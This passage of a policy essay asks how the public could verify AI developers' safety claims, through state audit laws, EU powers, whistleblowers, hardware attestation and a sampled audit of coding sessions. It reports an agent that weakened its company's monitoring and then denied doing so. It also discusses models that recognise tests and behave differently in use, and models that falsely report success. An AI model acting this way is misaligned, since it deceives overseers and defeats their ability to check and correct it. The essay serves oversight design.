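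These duties make it riskier for a company to keep quiet, but they don't let the public check much. In California, nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. State legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the yearly summaries will not identify the models. The system could reassure people who trust state officials to act on what they read, but it offers little to those who think officials and technology companies protect each other.

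The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to explain any material departure from the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and describe what kind of material it removed and why.

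An auditor could therefore fail a developer, and the public would see at least part of the verdict. But the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means writing a safety framework, following it and reporting on it. Developers set the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, so a company whose model deceives people could pass by faithfully following a modest framework. The law also lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that weakened audits in other industries.

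It is also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the objection that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but no agreed criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI.

Illinois, like New York, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but it defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, so this law would also have allowed the month OpenAI took to report it. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.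 OpenAI's agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it might qualify, depending on how a court interpreted the condition about risk.

Illinois's AI safety law may have an advantage with voters who distrust one party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records sponsors from both parties and votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. If the president attacked a particular audit, support from both parties might not last.

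The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand the necessary access. It can restrict a model's availability in Europe and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can't choose a more lenient examiner, or ignore the findings and keep selling in Europe. An American who distrusts both the companies and the current administration might give some credence to a favourable finding from the Commission. Others may see it as a foreign regulator with its own reasons for hindering American companies.

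### Liability, whistleblowers and uninvited researchers

The Illinois law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they make them reasonably and in good faith. Some assurances that a company could otherwise make without penalty now carry the risk of a fine, and that risk is greater for a dishonest company, as Spence's test requires. But the fines are low, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a false statement had a one in ten chance of coming to light, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000, for a company with revenue of over $500 million. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, so an injured citizen would have to sue under a different one.

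Larger lawsuits could make an assurance more costly to fake, but they could also make companies less willing to write things down. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, warns that audit findings may become evidence in court and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications confidential. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might also sue the auditor. An auditor is usually much smaller than its client, so it may decline to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing.

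Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable for harm. They are much warier of offering developers protection in return for undergoing an audit. If the audit were shallow, the developer would gain immunity and a reassuring certificate without making its model any safer.

Whistleblowers can see what a company would hide from an auditor. Suppose 50 employees know that a safety claim is false. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 39%. At 5% each, it is 92%. Modest legal protection could therefore make a report much more likely. California protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois also bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

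An absence of whistleblowers could then count in a developer's favour, even with someone who thinks its executives are liars, but only if the public knows that nobody has come forward. Both states exempt employees' reports from public records laws, which protects the employees but also means outsiders can't tell whether anyone has complained. Officials could publish the number of complaints about each developer without revealing their contents, though some teams are so small that even the number might identify someone.

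Outside researchers who dislike a company have a motive to find its mistakes, and developers don't choose them. They also take legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist letter, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, cite an auditor who called the law the biggest barrier, because collecting data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service and may count as a computer crime. But at least one federal court has refused to treat such research as criminal.

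Developers could immediately remove some of this risk by promising that researchers who follow published rules will not be sued or have their accounts suspended. A company with a badly behaved model would have more to lose from such a promise, so making it would be a reasonably good signal that a company's model behaves well. The researchers' findings might persuade people who would dismiss any official auditor. But uninvited researchers can test only the public version of a model, and failing to find deception there is weak evidence about models the company has not released.

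### What cryptography can prove

After an audit, a developer could secretly replace the model with a cheaper or less careful one. Technical methods can rule this out with much less reliance on anyone's word.

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A standard mathematical function can turn any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing a single number changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same fingerprint. After testing a model, the auditors publish its fingerprint.

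Later, when the developer runs a model for customers, a specially designed chip calculates the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This is called hardware attestation. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key and compare the two fingerprints. If they are the same, the chip loaded the model that the auditors tested. The developer has to include the hidden instructions and safety filters in the fingerprint too, because the same weights can behave quite differently with other instructions.

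A related method protects secrets during the test itself. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because the developer could train on them, and the developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the weights. Both can load their material into a sealed part of a chip, which releases only the agreed results. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

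Fingerprints can also stop an auditor or developer from changing the test afterwards. The auditor or developer would publish the fingerprint of the full list of questions and the pass mark before starting, then release the list later so that others could check that it matched. This wouldn't stop a developer from practising in private and submitting the model only when it expected to pass.

None of these methods can show that a model is aligned. A chip can sign a deceptive model's fingerprint as well as an honest one's. Attestation proves that the customer is using the model that passed the test, but that model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, and it may behave differently in use. To prove that a model never deceives anyone, mathematicians would need an exact definition of deception and a way to work out from the weights what the model would do in every situation.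 They have not agreed on a definition, and they have nothing close to such a method for models of this size.

Attestation also requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the building. Most people can't check a digital signature, so they would have to believe specialists who say it is valid. The method is most likely to persuade technically minded sceptics who specifically suspect a swap. Others might overestimate it, like the woman in the British focus groups who relied on a website's padlock symbol.

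### Who vouches for the verifier?

Every check so far requires the public to trust somebody new. If people doubt the auditor, a board can inspect the auditor, but then they can doubt the board. Inspection does seem to help. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found financial auditors did better work when the American oversight board could inspect them. But a person who thinks the whole establishment is on the companies' side has no reason to stop doubting at any particular layer.

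The suspicious neighbour needs several sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, rather than a final authority he trusts completely. In the worked example, favourable reports from two auditors, each with an even chance of being captured, raised his belief from 0.60 to 0.80. If the second favourable report came instead from the hostile officials imagined earlier, who often condemn safe models, his belief should rise to 0.92. The officials are worse judges than an honest auditor, but their bias is the opposite of a captured auditor's.

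This works only if the verifiers don't share a blind spot. If a fifth of unsafe models could recognise every available test and behave exactly like safe ones, no number of favourable reports based on those tests should raise the neighbour's confidence that the model is safe above 0.88. Adding auditors can reduce doubts about people much more easily than doubts about methods. Verifiers who publish their methods let critics look for a blind spot, but publishing the test questions lets developers train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure immediately and the questions once auditors stop using them.

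An auditor can also earn trust through a record of adverse findings. Suppose an auditor has examined ten other models, and the neighbour is sure that about four in ten models are unsafe. If the auditor failed three of the ten, he should lower his estimate that it is captured from 50% to about 4%. A favourable report on the next model would then raise his belief that the model is safe to 85%, compared with 71% without that record. If the auditor passed all ten, he should be 99% sure that it is captured, and an eleventh pass should barely change his belief about that model's safety. An auditor could exploit this by failing a few small companies and passing the largest one, so the record needs to show which companies failed as well as how many.

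Politically mixed panels rely on the parties' opposed interests. It may be hard to find specialists in deception tests whom both parties accept, but the parties could nominate observers, as they do for vote counts. The observers could check, without understanding how a model works, that the auditors drew the sample at random, used the questions they had sealed beforehand, and published every result. If a Republican and a Democrat both confirmed this, voters would have less reason to worry about the auditors' politics.

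### Checks that persuade too well

Companies that want to look trustworthy can use any research on which checks persuade people. A developer could adopt the persuasive features, such as a seal, a clear diagram and a panel with someone from each party, and leave out the expensive access. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI borrowed credibility from the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. Clearview advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups according to a method from the ACLU, while it faced lawsuits over how it had obtained people's photographs.

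The Illinois audits could cause a similar misunderstanding without any dishonesty. A developer might truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found it in substantial compliance with the state's AI safety law. Many people would probably take this to mean the model was safe.

Companies would advertise bad audits even if good ones were kept obscure, so a better safeguard is to put the information a careful reader needs where a casual reader will see it. In the experiment on labels for a recruitment system, participants weren't told how often the certifying foundation rejected systems. A seal could show what claim the auditor tested and how many of the last ten models failed. Researchers could then randomly show people seals from strict or lax auditors. If people trusted both equally, the seal would be giving the lax auditor trust it had not earned, and its designers should change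 it before anyone used it.

### A design for one claim

The claim "This model will not deceive its users" is too vague to audit. A developer could instead claim that when its model fails at a programming task, it falsely reports success less than once in every 200 failures. Auditors can test this by running the model's code. They can also use real work instead of invented tests, which makes it less likely that the model will detect the test.

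The developer stores records of programming sessions from customers who have agreed to take part, and publishes a fingerprint of each day's records that night. Customers with their own copies can check that the developer has included their sessions. After a month, a public draw decides which sessions the auditors examine, so neither the company nor the model could have known beforehand which ones they would be. Attestation shows which version of the model was used in those sessions.

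A public fund, paid for by a levy on large developers, would assign one team of auditors, and critics of the company would choose another. The levy would have a precedent, since Illinois can charge large developers fees from January 2027 to cover the cost of running its law. Both teams would examine 2,000 sessions in which the model failed. If it fails one task in ten, finding them would mean sorting through about 20,000 sessions. Software could do the first sorting, provided that people recheck every apparent false report and a random sample of the rest. Observers from both parties would watch the draw and the count.

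The model passes if each team finds no more than four false reports of success among the 2,000 failures. A model that misreports one failure in 200 would pass a single team's test about 3% of the time, and a worse model would pass less often. A model that misreports one in 1,000 would pass 95% of the time. A model just within the limit would usually fail, so a developer would be wise to make a slightly weaker claim than it believes to be true.

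Suppose a reader starts with a 0.60 belief that the rate is one in 1,000 and thinks the alternative is one in 200. If she trusts the procedure, a pass from one team should raise her belief to 0.98. A neighbour with the same starting belief might think there is a one in five chance that someone has rigged the exercise to pass 95% of models regardless of their rate. His belief should rise only to 0.87. Tripling the sample would hardly raise it further, because almost all his remaining doubt is about the people running the exercise, which is the doubt that the second team and the observers are meant to address.

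Both teams publish their counts whatever the result, with a one-page explanation of the steps. If the model fails, the developer has to withdraw the claim, and the failure stays on a public register. If it passes, the result stops being valid when the developer changes the model or its instructions. A developer that falsifies the records pays a fine larger than the gain from passing.

| Feature | Support |
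|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Experimental: people value external AI audits more than self-audits |
| Central assignment and payment | Experimental for accuracy, since central payment improved environmental audits; conjecture for AI and for public belief |
| Publishing all results | Experimental for election audits; conjecture for AI |
| One-page explanation | Experimental for election audits, though the effect of similar messages faded within a week; conjecture for AI |
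| Observers from both parties | Experimental for elections, where a message about two-party oversight raised trust; conjecture for AI |
| Second team chosen by critics | Conjecture |
| Fingerprints, attestation and a public draw | Sound in principle against tampering; conjecture for public belief |
| Register of failures, automatic expiry and large fines | Conjecture |

Customers who agree to share their sessions may differ from those who don't, and a model might behave worse with the second group. The design also covers only one kind of lie in one kind of work. An agent that developers use only inside the company, like the one in the Medicare portal, would need its own claim and sample.
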